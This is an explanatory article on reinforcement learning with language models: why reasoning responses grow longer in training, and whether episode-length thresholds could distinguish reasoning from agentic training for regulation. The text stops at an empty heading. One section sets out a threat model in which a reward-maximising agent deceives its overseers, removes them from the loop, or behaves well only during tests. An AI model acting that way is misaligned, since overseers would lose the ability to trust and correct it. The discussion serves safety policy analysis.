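# Long Reasoning Responses and Episode-Length Limits on AI Training

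## What a training episode is, and why limits on its length have been proposed

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by having it attempt tasks, scoring each attempt, and adjusting the program to make whatever scored well more likely next time. AI companies use it to improve large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, at mathematics, programming and, increasingly, computer work that takes many steps. Some researchers fear that this training could turn a model from a tool, which answers and stops, into an autonomous agent that pursues goals over long periods. One possible safeguard is to limit how long each attempt can run during training. Whether such a limit could work depends on what makes an attempt long, because a model that is only reasoning about a hard equation may write more text than one that is searching the web or editing files.

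### How reinforcement learning trains a language model

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which average roughly three quarters of an English word. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, picks one according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. Training on human writing sets the initial probabilities, and reinforcement learning then changes them in a loop. The developer gives the model a prompt, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer. The model writes several responses, which differ because the model picks each token partly at random. A grader, often a simple program that compares the final answer with the correct one, gives each response a numerical reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-reward responses more probable and low-reward responses less so.

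Suppose the model writes eight responses and two of them are correct. Those two earn a reward of 1 and the other six earn 0, so the average is 0.25. In a common form of the method, the algorithm scores each response by subtracting that average from its reward, which gives each correct response +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. It then shifts the probability of every token in a response according to that score. The calculation doesn't identify which line of a correct response contained the key idea. The first token gets the same credit as the last, even if the reward arrives fifty thousand tokens later. The reward horizon is the distance between a choice and the reward that reinforces it, and it can be measured in tokens, actions or time.

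An episode, which researchers also call a rollout, is one complete attempt, from the prompt to the reward. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, uses the word similarly, for an attempt that runs from a defined start to success, failure or a time-out. In older reinforcement learning, the environment usually determined when an episode ended, such as when the program lost the game or the robot ran out of steps. With language models, the length of a response "emerges from the model's own policy" (the rule that determines what a system does next), as another survey, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), explains. The model itself ends the response, so the length of an episode is partly a product of training and can grow as training continues, as it did with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025. Developers can limit the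 length with a response cap, which is the maximum number of tokens the model may generate in one episode, or with a penalty on the reward that increases as a response overruns its target.

### Episodes of thinking and episodes of acting

In a single-turn reasoning episode, a model receives a prompt, writes one response and gets a grade, with no outside input in between. The prompt might be a problem like those in school mathematics competitions, such as "For how many positive integers n below 1,000 is n² + n divisible by 7?" The model first writes a chain of thought, the reasoning text that comes before its final answer. It might factor the expression into n(n + 1), state that 7 must divide either n or n + 1, count 142 numbers of each sort, recount to check, and answer 284. A program then checks the answer, and the episode ends. The model writes every token of the chain of thought, which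 might be two hundred tokens long or two hundred thousand.

Now suppose the task is to find the year in which the architect of the Viipuri Library received the Royal Gold Medal, and the model can use a search engine. It begins by writing a search query as a tool call, which is text in a fixed format that the surrounding software recognises and carries out. The software runs the search and adds the results to the model's input. The model learns from them that Alvar Aalto designed the library, which lets it search for his awards. It then opens a page and answers 1957. The search results are outside observations, meaning text or data that enters the episode after the prompt and that the model did not write. An episode in which the model acts, receives results from an environment and acts again is called an agentic episode.

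Definitions of AI agents are often based on this cycle. The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes an agent from a workflow or a prompt by its loop of gathering context, taking an action and observing the outcome. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) emphasizes that a language model determines the actions, their order and their number while the system is running. Its example is a customer service agent that retrieves a support ticket, looks up the customer's account, drafts a reply, checks the draft against company policy and sends it. The sent reply reaches a person, unlike a line of algebra in a chain of thought.

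Agentic episodes can run to dozens of turns. *Long-MDR* (2026) describes the training of a research agent that may use its tools for up to 75 turns. The researchers began with a lower limit and raised it as the model improved, because early in training the extra turns mostly prolonged attempts that had already gone wrong. Limits on episode length are thus already an ordinary part of the engineering, used here because of cost and the quality of the learning signal. Long agentic episodes also make it harder to assign credit to individual choices. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of this problem, points out that a choice of strategy in the first turn may have consequences that appear only many turns later. A single reward at the end does not show which choice mattered.

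"Long" can therefore refer to separate things. Chen and colleagues define a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions, actions or interactions it requires, and distinguish this from context length, the number of tokens a model can attend to at once. A long-horizon task can fit within a short context if the harness, the software that runs the loop around the model, keeps summarising what has happened so far. The two kinds of length can also change differently during training. In one experiment in *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025), researchers trained web-browsing agents with up to 20 steps per episode. As training went on, the agents took more steps but wrote slightly fewer tokens per action.

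### Why long horizons worry people

In April 2024, *Science* published *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a short policy article by Cohen, Kolt and three colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known figures in the field. They argued that regulators should forbid developers to build sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents" and should strictly control the resources needed to build one. They defined a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer one plan over another when it expects the first to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. They gave no minimum length for that horizon.

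They argue that if a system chooses its actions to maximise its reward, and people may at some point withhold that reward, a capable system would have an incentive to deceive them or remove them from the loop. The length of the horizon matters because such a scheme takes time to produce reward. An agent that considers only the next few seconds gains nothing from winning its overseers' trust this month to escape their control next year. In a 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy, Michael Cohen, the lead author, summarised the case by saying that very advanced reinforcement learning agents will probably be very good at maximising reward, and that truly maximising reward requires eliminating threats to it. Cohen thinks safety tests would not settle the matter, since an agent that recognises a test has every reason to behave well until the test ends.

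This argument holds only if the agent is capable enough, escape is possible, and the system chooses actions for the sake of reward, which a trained language model may or may not do. Cohen conceded that some long-term planning agents would be harmless or even "magnificent", but said nobody has a solid understanding of how to make that kind. He also described the chatbots of the time as technically reinforcement learners, but weak ones that drew their strength from imitating human text. That point is less reassuring now, because he gave the interview on September 6, 2024, a few days before OpenAI released o1, the model that made large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought famous.

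An older design of Cohen's, Boxed Myopic AI, shows the link between planning horizons and training episodes most clearly. The agent works inside a sealed room with a human user and cares only about the reward it receives within the current episode. When the user presses the button to leave, the episode ends before the door opens. The agent may fully understand how its advice will affect the outside world, but the rewards it cares about are fixed before any effect gets out, so it has no reason to plan for anything beyond the room. Cohen thought that people could build such a system, though it would be somewhat inconvenient because an agent closed off in this way cannot deal with the economy at high frequency.

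Cohen's design protects people by keeping a door closed, and the conversation behind it could in principle last for days. A ten-minute episode with access to a bank account would offer no such protection. A limit on episode length keeps Cohen's idea of a bounded episode but leaves out the barrier. The reasoning behind such a limit is that short training episodes produce short-sighted models, and that short-sighted models are safer.

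Cohen's own suggestions for drawing the regulatory line were looser. He suggested listing dangerous capabilities and estimating what resources and training regime an agent with those capabilities would need. He mentioned the amount of computation as a first cut, though he called it crude. He expected any such boundary to catch some harmless systems and was not optimistic about drawing a tight one.

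### Osogami's cap on consecutive actions

The proposal closest to a length limit comes from Takayuki Osogami, a researcher at IBM in Tokyo. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) begins by criticizing the usual regulatory measure, the amount of computation a developer uses to train a model. Newer systems get much of their ability from computation they perform while running, when they reason and search for plans, and a threshold on training computation does not count this. Measuring the running computation instead would be difficult. Researchers know much less about how abilities grow with it, and it is unclear where a single run begins and ends, because several copies of an agent can work in parallel and one run can store results for another to use. An agent that keeps learning can also learn from a long search how to do the same thing with little computation.

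Osogami therefore proposes to count actions. Earlier work on safe agents mostly judges an action by the state of the world in which the agent takes it. Osogami argues that this cannot work for preventing human extinction or a global catastrophe, because nobody can list the states that would lead there or observe the whole world to check for them. Actions are easier to handle because designers decide what an agent can do and can leave out anything dangerous in itself, and the agent can record what it has done. The proposal targets the remaining risk that many individually harmless actions add up to something harmful.

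Under the rule, a sequence of actions is "acceptable" if its existential risk is low and "strongly acceptable" if it is very low. Once there is sufficient evidence that all sequences of length T − 1 are strongly acceptable from any starting state of the world, sequences of length T count as acceptable. For example, if experience has shown that 49 consecutive actions are very safe, the agent may take 50 on its own and must then stop or consult a human. If 50 also prove very safe in practice, the limit can rise to 51. Osogami compares this to the reasoning behind limits on training computation, where long experience with models of one size makes people willing to accept the next size up.

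The weak point is the word "all", because an agent with only ten possible actions has 10⁴⁹ different sequences of length 49, and testing can cover only a tiny fraction of them. The evidence would have to come from the sequences that agents actually produce, and an agent that behaves well as long as it thinks someone is watching would produce reassuring evidence right up to the limit. Osogami calls the idea a baseline for further research and grants that length does not directly measure risk, since many long sequences are harmless. He claims that the space of dangerous sequences grows as the permitted length grows.

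Developers or deployers would submit an action space, an autonomy limit and safety evidence to a regulator. The action space describes what the agent may do without asking. The autonomy limit is the maximum number of consecutive actions the agent may take before a human must intervene, with an explanation of how the developer counts them. The safety evidence consists of test results and operating history for shorter sequences of actions. The regulator would use these to decide on deployment, with different limits for different types of agent. In Osogami's view, an agent is not yet fit for use if its action space is so open-ended that nobody can vouch for the individual actions.

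How the developer counts actions affects what a limit would restrict. Osogami suggests counting actions with tangible effects on the environment, such as calls to outside software or dealings with people. Generating individual tokens, or updating an internal state while reasoning, "may be too fine-grained to warrant consideration". By that count, the competition problem above involves at most one action, delivering the answer, however long the chain of thought. The library question involves an action for every search and every page. So the one worked-out proposal to limit the length of what agents do would probably not restrict long reasoning. This is in some tension with Osogami's complaint that existing rules don't account for what systems gain by reasoning while they run.

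### From operation to training

Osogami's rule limits how far a finished agent may go before a person steps in, and he wants it to apply regardless of how the developer built the agent. He does not extend it to training episodes. Doing so would require assuming that a model trained only on short episodes will be poor at long autonomous work, or disinclined to do it. That assumption is open to doubt, because a developer can put the model into a harness that calls it repeatedly, and according to Chen and colleagues, the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness.

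A rule about training would still have practical advantages. It would apply once, at the developer's premises, whereas a limit on autonomous operation has to hold in every copy of a model, wherever it runs. The maximum length of an episode is normally a setting in the training code, where inspectors could read it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) includes reviews of training code among 28 ways governments might check compliance with an international halt on advanced AI, though it leaves open which research such a halt should forbid.

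No law, treaty draft or developer policy appears to set a threshold on episode length. Most thresholds in law and in treaty proposals are based on training computation, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such proposals. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic arithmetic steps. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a much stricter draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring above 10²², and ban further training of existing models with more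 than 10²³.

Limits of this kind hardly depend on episode length. A developer could use the same budget for ten million episodes of 1,000 tokens or a hundred thousand episodes of 100,000 tokens, since both total ten billion tokens and take roughly the same compute to process. A length limit could be added to the draft treaty's whitelist of approved training techniques, which monitored runs must follow, and the treaty's definition of training methods covers reinforcement learning algorithms. But its articles on definitions and on training do not mention episode length.

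More recent proposals take other approaches. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest options such as reserving minimum shares of computing power for outside customers and for published safety work, or allowing companies to automate AI research only with models that finished training about nine months earlier. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, sets out five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, come closer to the distinction between tools and agents. They would measure agency from patterns in a model's internal activity that reflect rigid preferences, independent operation and persistence towards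 a goal, and would let regulators set limits on it. The method has not yet been tested across different kinds of agent.

A length threshold is a rule that treats training as agentic, or forbids it, when episodes exceed a stated number of tokens. Much of its appeal is that a token count is easier to obtain and harder to dispute than readings of a model's internal activity. The rule treats length as a sign of extended action, but extended thinking makes episodes just as long.

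## Why reasoning responses get longer during training

The public evidence that reasoning responses lengthen during reinforcement learning begins with DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied reinforcement learning directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model that had only learned to predict text. They skipped the usual step of first training the model to imitate worked solutions, because they suspected that human solutions would limit it by leaving out checks and second thoughts. They prompted the model to reason before answering, without advising it how to reason or for how long.

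At each training step, the model answered 32 questions 16 times each. Responses were capped at 32,768 tokens until step 8,200, when the researchers raised the cap to 65,536. Training ended at step 10,400. The average response to the training questions grew steadily, into the thousands of tokens, and accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of problems from an American high school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Both length and accuracy jumped when the researchers raised the cap.

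A curve like this can have several causes. Longer reasoning may solve more problems, a higher cap allows longer responses, and the formula that turns rewards into parameter changes can favour long responses whether or not they help. A length threshold does more harm if it cuts tokens that lead to correct answers than if it cuts tokens that come from a quirk in the formula.

### The algorithm and the reward

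DeepSeek used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which scores each response against the other responses to the same question. It subtracts the group's average reward, as in the earlier example with eight responses, and then divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

Here rᵢ is the reward for response i, and Aᵢ is called its advantage. If 4 of the 16 responses are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are correct, or all are wrong, no response stands out and the question teaches the model nothing. The algorithm then adjusts the model to increase this quantity:

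average over i of min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − βD

The ratio ρᵢ is the probability of response i under the adjusted model, divided by its probability under the model that generated it. The quantity goes up when good responses become more probable and bad ones become less probable. Clipping removes the benefit of moving ρᵢ very far from 1 in a single update. D measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy of itself, and β is a small weight, here 0.001.

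Simple rules set the reward, giving equal weight to whether the final answer was right and whether the reasoning and answer were inside the proper tags. Nobody graded the reasoning, and length carried no penalty, except that a response that hit the cap before reaching an answer could not be correct. Guo and colleagues suggest that an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), might have held the length down. PPO usually subtracts a small penalty at every token for drift from a reference model, and those penalties add up over a long response.

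### How rewarding answers can favour checking

Suppose that 4 of the 16 responses to a question check their work, and 2 of those 4 are correct. Of the 12 that do not check, 3 are correct. With 5 correct responses, each correct one has an advantage of 1.48 and each wrong one −0.67. The responses with a check therefore average +0.40, and those without average −0.13. The update tends to make checking more probable, including the word "wait" that introduced it, although the grader scored only final answers. More of the model's responses to similar questions will then include a check, which makes them longer. Backtracking can spread in the same way, since abandoning a failing approach gives the model another chance at the answer.

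DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training record fits this account. Guo and colleagues counted words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" in its responses and found that they became five to seven times as common. Accuracy also improved most on the hardest problems, where extra reasoning would be expected to help. On the MATH dataset, which grades problems from 1 to 5 by difficulty, the model soon reached 90–95% on levels 1 to 3, while its accuracy on level 5 rose from about 55% to 90% over the whole run. But these results don't prove that the checking caused the improvement. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and surged after step 8,000, close to when the researchers doubled the cap.

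Reinforcement learning of this kind also needs existing behavior to amplify, so the starting model must already check its work now and then. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave DeepSeek-V3-Base 500 MATH questions and found that it wrote things like "Aha" and "wait" before any reinforcement learning. One possible source is the web text it learned from, which, according to Guo and colleagues, included many answers written by OpenAI's models. Liu and colleagues also found that the finished DeepSeek-R1-Zero reflected on its work more often than the base model, but that its responses with reflection were not necessarily more accurate. Hard problems probably prompt more reflection, which could hide a real benefit, but the finding is still a reason not to treat length as a measure of good reasoning.

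Some of the growth is waste. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) found that reinforcement learning lengthened responses even to problems the model could already solve every time, though it lengthened responses to hard problems more. The researchers argue that training on hard problems makes the model more likely to write words that open a new stretch of reasoning, and that this carries over to easy problems because the same model answers both.

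A model can also write more because its attempt is failing. In *Re²* (2026), a model trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, produced steadily longer chains of thought as it reflected, corrected errors and switched strategies more often. The wrong chains were noticeably longer than the correct ones, because the model often kept trying to fix a bad start. The choice of training problems therefore affects length too. In *Dynamics-Predictive Sampling for Active RL Finetuning of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), average length rose sooner when the training system favoured problems that the model solved only some of the time. The researchers also note that models tend to continue almost to the length limit when a problem has no solution.

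### Raising the response cap

A cap affects what a model learns as well as where its responses stop. Under a cap of 32,768 tokens, a line of reasoning that needs 40,000 is cut off before it can reach an answer and earn the reward for one, so training makes it less probable. After the cap doubles, the same reasoning can succeed. This plausibly explains the jump in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's length and accuracy at step 8,200, though the researchers did not report a comparison run with the old cap.

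Later developers planned such increases in advance. According to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's results, the makers of the DeepScaleR model raised the cap from 8,000 tokens to 16,000 and then 24,000, and performance improved at each stage. In *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe borrowing the idea for their Skywork-OR1 models and raising the cap to about 32,000 tokens.

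He and colleagues began with a lower cap mainly to save computation. They started from smaller models that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, the more polished successor to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and whose responses on AIME 2024 already averaged over 10,000 tokens. Generating thousands of responses that long takes a lot of computation, and they found that the lower cap saved a good deal of it without limiting later progress.

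A low cap at the start cuts off many responses. Some of these may have been on their way to the right answer, so marking them wrong could penalize sound reasoning. He and colleagues tried leaving cut-off responses out of the calculation, but this brought no advantage in the later stages. They counted these responses as failures instead, because that made the model use tokens more efficiently. The early stages of such a schedule therefore push the model to be brief, and the later stages relax that pressure.

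The later stages also used harder problems. Before each new stage, He and colleagues removed the problems that the model had answered correctly every time in the previous one. Harder problems tend to draw longer responses, so if the average length goes up after a change of stage, the new cap may be only part of the reason.

Responses do not necessarily grow to fill a higher cap. The survey reports that Light-R1, another reasoning model, settled at about 9,000 tokens per response during training under a cap of 24,000. In DAPO's training, the average converged to around 5,000 under a cap of 16,000. A regulator who looked only at the cap in the training code would have overestimated the typical response length in both runs by a factor of around three.

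### Length bias in the loss

Small choices in the loss, the formula that a training algorithm minimises, can lengthen responses. Liu and colleagues traced one such effect to a common form of GRPO, which divides each response's contribution by its number of tokens. This division changes how strongly the algorithm reinforces each token, even though it appears to treat long and short responses equally.

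Suppose the model writes four responses to a question, two correct and two wrong, and each pair has one short and one long response. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so the advantage is +1 for the correct responses and −1 for the wrong ones. The table shows the weight on each token when the algorithm divides by the response's own length and when it divides by a fixed number, here 4,000.

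| Response | Tokens | Advantage | Weight per token, own length | Weight per token, fixed number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, correct | 1,000 | +1 | +0.001 | +0.00025 |
| Long, correct | 4,000 | +1 | +0.00025 | +0.00025 |
| Short, wrong | 1,000 | −1 | −0.001 | −0.00025 |
| Long, wrong | 4,000 | −1 | −0.00025 | −0.00025 |

Dividing by response length gives the long wrong response only a quarter of the short one's penalty per token. Among correct responses the bias favours short ones, so training should produce short correct responses and long wrong ones. Liu and colleagues show that the division is not mathematically justified, because the gradient of the expected reward (the direction of change that raises it fastest) is a plain sum over tokens. Their corrected version, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), removes both this division and the division by the standard deviation.

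A small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, was trained on MATH problems with both ordinary GRPO and the corrected version, Dr. GRPO. Responses grew along with the reward under both, which suggests that part of the growth is real. With ordinary GRPO, responses kept growing even when the reward had almost stopped improving, but with Dr. GRPO they did not. Dr. GRPO also made wrong answers on the test problems much shorter without hurting the model's reasoning performance.

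*RL in Name Only?* (2025) supports the idea that failures drive the effect. In its experiments, a simpler training method produced longer responses when it used both correct and incorrect examples than when it used only correct ones. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) describes the same mechanism, but correcting the length bias did not change the result of its main comparison, between learning from successes and learning from failures.

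The same bias appears in code for PPO as well as GRPO. Liu and colleagues checked five popular open-source implementations of PPO, and all five divided by response length, although the published formula does not. Several groups had used such code to reproduce DeepSeek's result, so the growth in their response lengths is weaker confirmation of that result than it seemed. It is unclear how much the bias affected DeepSeek-R1-Zero itself. Liu and colleagues argue that it may account for some of the growth, but the objective printed in *DeepSeek-R1* treats each response as a whole and does not divide by length.

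*Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a much larger experiment, seems at first to contradict this. The researchers trained a trillion-parameter model and left out the division by length in the first stage because they wanted longer responses. The chains of thought became so long, repetitive and circular that they destabilised the training. The researchers then collected the shortest correct response to each question, used the model to cut redundant text, and retrained the original base model on the results. When they resumed reinforcement learning, they restored the division to keep responses from growing again.

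The table helps reconcile the two findings. With a fixed divisor, each token counts the same, so the long correct response has a total weight of 1 and the short correct one only 0.25. Tang and colleagues wanted this extra weight on long successes. Long failures also get extra negative weight, so the net effect depends on whether long responses are right more often than short ones. Liu and colleagues' comparison is cleaner because they changed only the normalisation, whereas Tang and colleagues also widened the response window during the first stage and changed the starting model before the second. But Liu and colleagues' model was much smaller, and nobody can predict from either result how a particular frontier model would behave.

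### Interrupted and unfinished responses

The system that generates responses can also bias training, in this case towards short ones. Large training runs share their chips with other jobs, which may interrupt the model mid-response. The simplest remedy is to restart the response from the beginning. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) calls this mathematically incorrect, because short responses are more likely to finish before an interruption.

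Suppose a response has a 10% chance of being interrupted in every 10,000 tokens. A 10,000-token response finishes without interruption 90% of the time, but a 100,000-token response does so only 35% of the time. If the model would otherwise write both lengths equally often, and the system starts a new response after each interruption, 72% of the finished responses will be short, so the model will learn mostly from short responses. DeepSeek avoids this by saving each token as the model writes it, so an interrupted response can continue from where it stopped.

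A related problem arises when training does not wait for every response to finish. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that DeepSeek now uses this asynchronous method for nearly all of its reinforcement learning. The system begins an update as soon as it has enough finished responses, so a few very long ones don't hold up the rest. But short responses finish first and dominate the early batches. To correct for this, DeepSeek limits how many responses from each dataset can be in progress at once and can discard some of the early short ones. Without such corrections, the average length in the early batches would partly reflect the order in which responses finished.

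### Where the growth stops

Mathematics may be an unusual case. *LongWriter-Zero* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO to train a model to think before writing long essays, reports and stories. The model that thought first wrote better, reaching a rating of about 1,200 in head-to-head comparisons with other models' writing, against 700 for a version that began writing at once. The average length of the thinking rose during training and then levelled off.

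Wu and colleagues argue that thinking before writing has a natural saturation point. Once a plan is good enough, more thinking amounts to drafting whole paragraphs in advance, which uses up space that the finished text needs. They think chains of thought in mathematics, by contrast, can expand almost without limit. Their experiment doesn't test this cleanly, because they capped each response at 14,000 tokens and separately rewarded the model for keeping to a suitable length. The final model also trained for only 150 steps of reinforcement learning, compared with DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 10,400. Under DeepSeek's conditions, the plateau might have come later or not at all.

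Responses can also get shorter during training. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports a drop in median response length for two models, Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B. Both began with long, sometimes repetitive chains of thought that often used up the token budget before reaching an answer. The researchers did not establish the cause, but they suggest that shorter responses may have helped the models finish within the budget. If so, the pressure to answer correctly, which lengthened DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses, shortened these because they had often been too long to finish.

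Response length varied most in *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), which studied models that answer questions about sound recordings. Under ordinary GRPO, the average response shrank almost to nothing as the model learned to answer with hardly any reasoning. With the paper's own reward but no length penalty, responses grew out of control without a matching gain in accuracy. Adding the penalty kept the length steady. In mathematics and programming, *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that accuracy peaked at an intermediate length.

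Response length therefore depends on the task, the cap and the loss, all of which developers choose. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has a setting, from 1 to 100, for how thoroughly it reasons, which its developers created by varying the length penalty during training. Two companies could train the same model on the same problems and report very different episode lengths. A company just above a legal threshold might get below it by correcting its loss as Liu and colleagues did, without making the model reason any worse.

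## Whether a token threshold can separate reasoning from agentic episodes

A token threshold can separate agentic training from reasoning training only if agentic episodes are usually longer, and in published training runs they often aren't. A search query is only a dozen or so tokens, so an agent can look up several facts and answer within a few thousand tokens, while a model working on a competition problem may write tens of thousands before answering. Other agents work for hours and take hundreds of actions. Because agentic episodes can be much shorter or much longer than reasoning episodes, it is hard to separate the two by length.

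### Reported episode lengths

Published token figures are easy to misread because they can refer to a cap during training, a limit when developers test the finished model, or the average number of tokens the model actually used. Only some counts include tool output.

*VSearcher* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to answer questions about pictures by searching the web. An episode could run to 30 steps, but the prompt was limited to 2,000 tokens and the response to 28,000. Search results and web pages counted towards the response limit, so a second model summarised each page before the agent read it. DeepSeek-R1-Zero used no tools, yet its responses could run to 65,536 tokens by the end of training. A regulator who applied a 50,000-token threshold to these caps would flag DeepSeek-R1-Zero but not the web agent.

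The caps are also a poor guide to the length of typical episodes. In *TRACE*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained search agents with a cap of 60 tool turns and 48,000 tokens. In 830 test episodes, each allowed up to 80 turns, the agent used its tools 3,742 times, or about 4.5 times per episode. In *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026) compared four methods of training search agents. With a budget of 32 turns, agents trained by two of the methods averaged about 8 searches, and those trained by the other two averaged about 4.

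Zhao and colleagues' standard set-up was much tighter, with a cap of 4 turns and 4,096 tokens. Three of the four methods scored about 5% higher with this set-up than with 32 turns, which the researchers attribute to the instability of training on long episodes. They also note that agents can answer almost all questions of this type within 8 searches.

Other agents take far more actions. The search agent in *REDSearcher* (2026) averaged about 100 tool calls. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes training on software tasks with a cap of 150 steps and 128,000 tokens, with the token cap lowered to 96,000 in a second stage. The agent in *KLong* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) learned to reproduce the results of machine learning papers. After training on another model's transcripts, it took almost nine hours and 733 turns on average. *LEXIHORIZON* (Nong, Wen and Liu, 2026) reports an agent that made 55 tool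 calls per episode but wrote only about 6,000 tokens.

On the reasoning side, the *Athena-Brain Technical Report* (2026) gives a cap of 16,000 tokens per response for the general reinforcement learning of a model designed to serve as a robot's brain. When testing its V4 models, DeepSeek allowed 384,000 tokens for reasoning at maximum effort, and 512,000 tokens and 500 steps for agents working on software or searching the web.

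| System | Type | Tokens | Tool calls or steps | Kind of figure | Tool output in token count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | Reasoning | About 5,000 | None | Training average | No tools |
| Light-R1 | Reasoning | About 9,000 | None | Training average | No tools |
| Athena-Brain, *Athena-Brain Technical Report* | Reasoning | 16,000 | None | Training cap | No tools |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Reasoning | 32,768, later 65,536 | None | Training cap | No tools |
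| DeepSeek-V4, maximum effort | Reasoning | 384,000 | None | Evaluation limit | No tools |
| Search agents, Zhao and colleagues | Agentic | 4,096 | 4 | Training cap | Unclear |
| The same, 32-turn budget | Agentic | – | About 4 or 8 | Measured average | – |
| VSearcher, Zhang and colleagues | Agentic | 28,000 | 30 | Training cap | Yes |
| TRACE, Tao and colleagues | Agentic | 48,000 | 60 | Training cap | Yes |
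| The same, in testing | Agentic | – | 4.5 | Measured average | – |
| LexiHorizon, Nong and colleagues | Agentic | 6,124 | 54.9 | Measured average | No |
| *REDSearcher* | Agentic | – | 100.6, later 90.1 | Measured average | – |
| *Maco-RL*, software tasks | Agentic | 128,000, later 96,000 | 150 | Training cap | Unclear |
| KLong, Liu, Ma and colleagues | Agentic | – | 732.7 | Measured average | – |
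| DeepSeek-V4, agents | Agentic | 512,000 | 500 | Evaluation limit | Yes |

Training caps range from 16,000 to 65,536 tokens for the reasoning models and from 4,096 to 128,000 for the agents, so the agents' range contains the reasoning models' range. The averages also overlap, because LexiHorizon, an agent, generated more tokens on average than DAPO and fewer than Light-R1. DeepSeek's evaluation limits are the best evidence for a threshold, because the same company set both limits and allowed its agents more tokens than its reasoning models. But the agents' limit is only a third higher, and it also has to cover everything their tools return.

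Most of these figures come from academic groups and from companies that publish their models. The most advanced agents may work for much longer during training, in which case a high threshold would catch them but still miss agents like VSearcher.

### The threshold as a classifier

A threshold is a simple classifier, a rule that sorts cases into two groups. Let F_R(k) be the share of reasoning episodes that are no longer than k tokens, and F_A(k) the share of agentic episodes that are no longer than k. If a regulator flags everything above k, the two kinds of error are:

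false positives = 1 − F_R(k)

false negatives = F_A(k)

The false positives are the reasoning episodes that are too long to pass, and the false negatives are the agentic episodes short enough to slip through. Their sum is:

1 − (F_R(k) − F_A(k))

A regulator who flagged episodes by tossing a coin would wrongly flag half of the reasoning episodes and wrongly pass half of the agentic ones, so the two error rates would add up to 1. A biased coin gives the same total, because any bias that lowers one error rate raises the other by the same amount. A threshold does better than a coin only if F_R(k) is greater than F_A(k), meaning that a larger share of reasoning episodes than of agentic ones falls below the threshold. Where agentic episodes tend to be shorter, the error rates add up to more than 1, and the regulator would do better to ignore length.

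Suppose there are ten episodes of each kind, with these invented lengths in thousands of tokens:

- Reasoning: 2, 5, 8, 12, 20, 35, 60, 90, 150, 300
- Agentic: 3, 4, 6, 9, 15, 18, 25, 40, 120, 400

| Threshold (tokens) | Reasoning wrongly flagged | Agentic wrongly passed | Sum of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 1.1 |
| 50,000 | 4 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 1.2 |
| 350,000 | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0.9 |

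The low and middle thresholds separate the episodes less accurately than a coin flip would. The high threshold does slightly better, but only because it flags the longest agentic episode and nothing else. No other threshold improves on 0.9 with these numbers.

The result depends on the episode lengths. If every agentic episode were ten times longer, the threshold of 50,000 tokens would wrongly pass only two of them, and the sum of the two error rates would fall to 0.6. Length would then help distinguish reasoning from agentic episodes. However, the threshold would still flag four of the ten reasoning episodes, because their lengths would not have changed.

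Adding the two error rates treats them as equally bad, but a regulator may think one missed agent is worse than several interrupted mathematics runs. That regulator would choose a low threshold. In the example, even the threshold of 10,000 tokens misses four of the ten agents. Catching all ten would require a threshold below 3,000 tokens, which would also flag nine of the ten reasoning episodes and so come close to banning reasoning training.

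Papers usually report caps and averages, so anyone drawing the real F_R and F_A has to guess most of both curves. The curves would also differ between developers, so a threshold that a regulator fitted to one company's episodes could perform worse than chance on another's.

### Tokens and decisions

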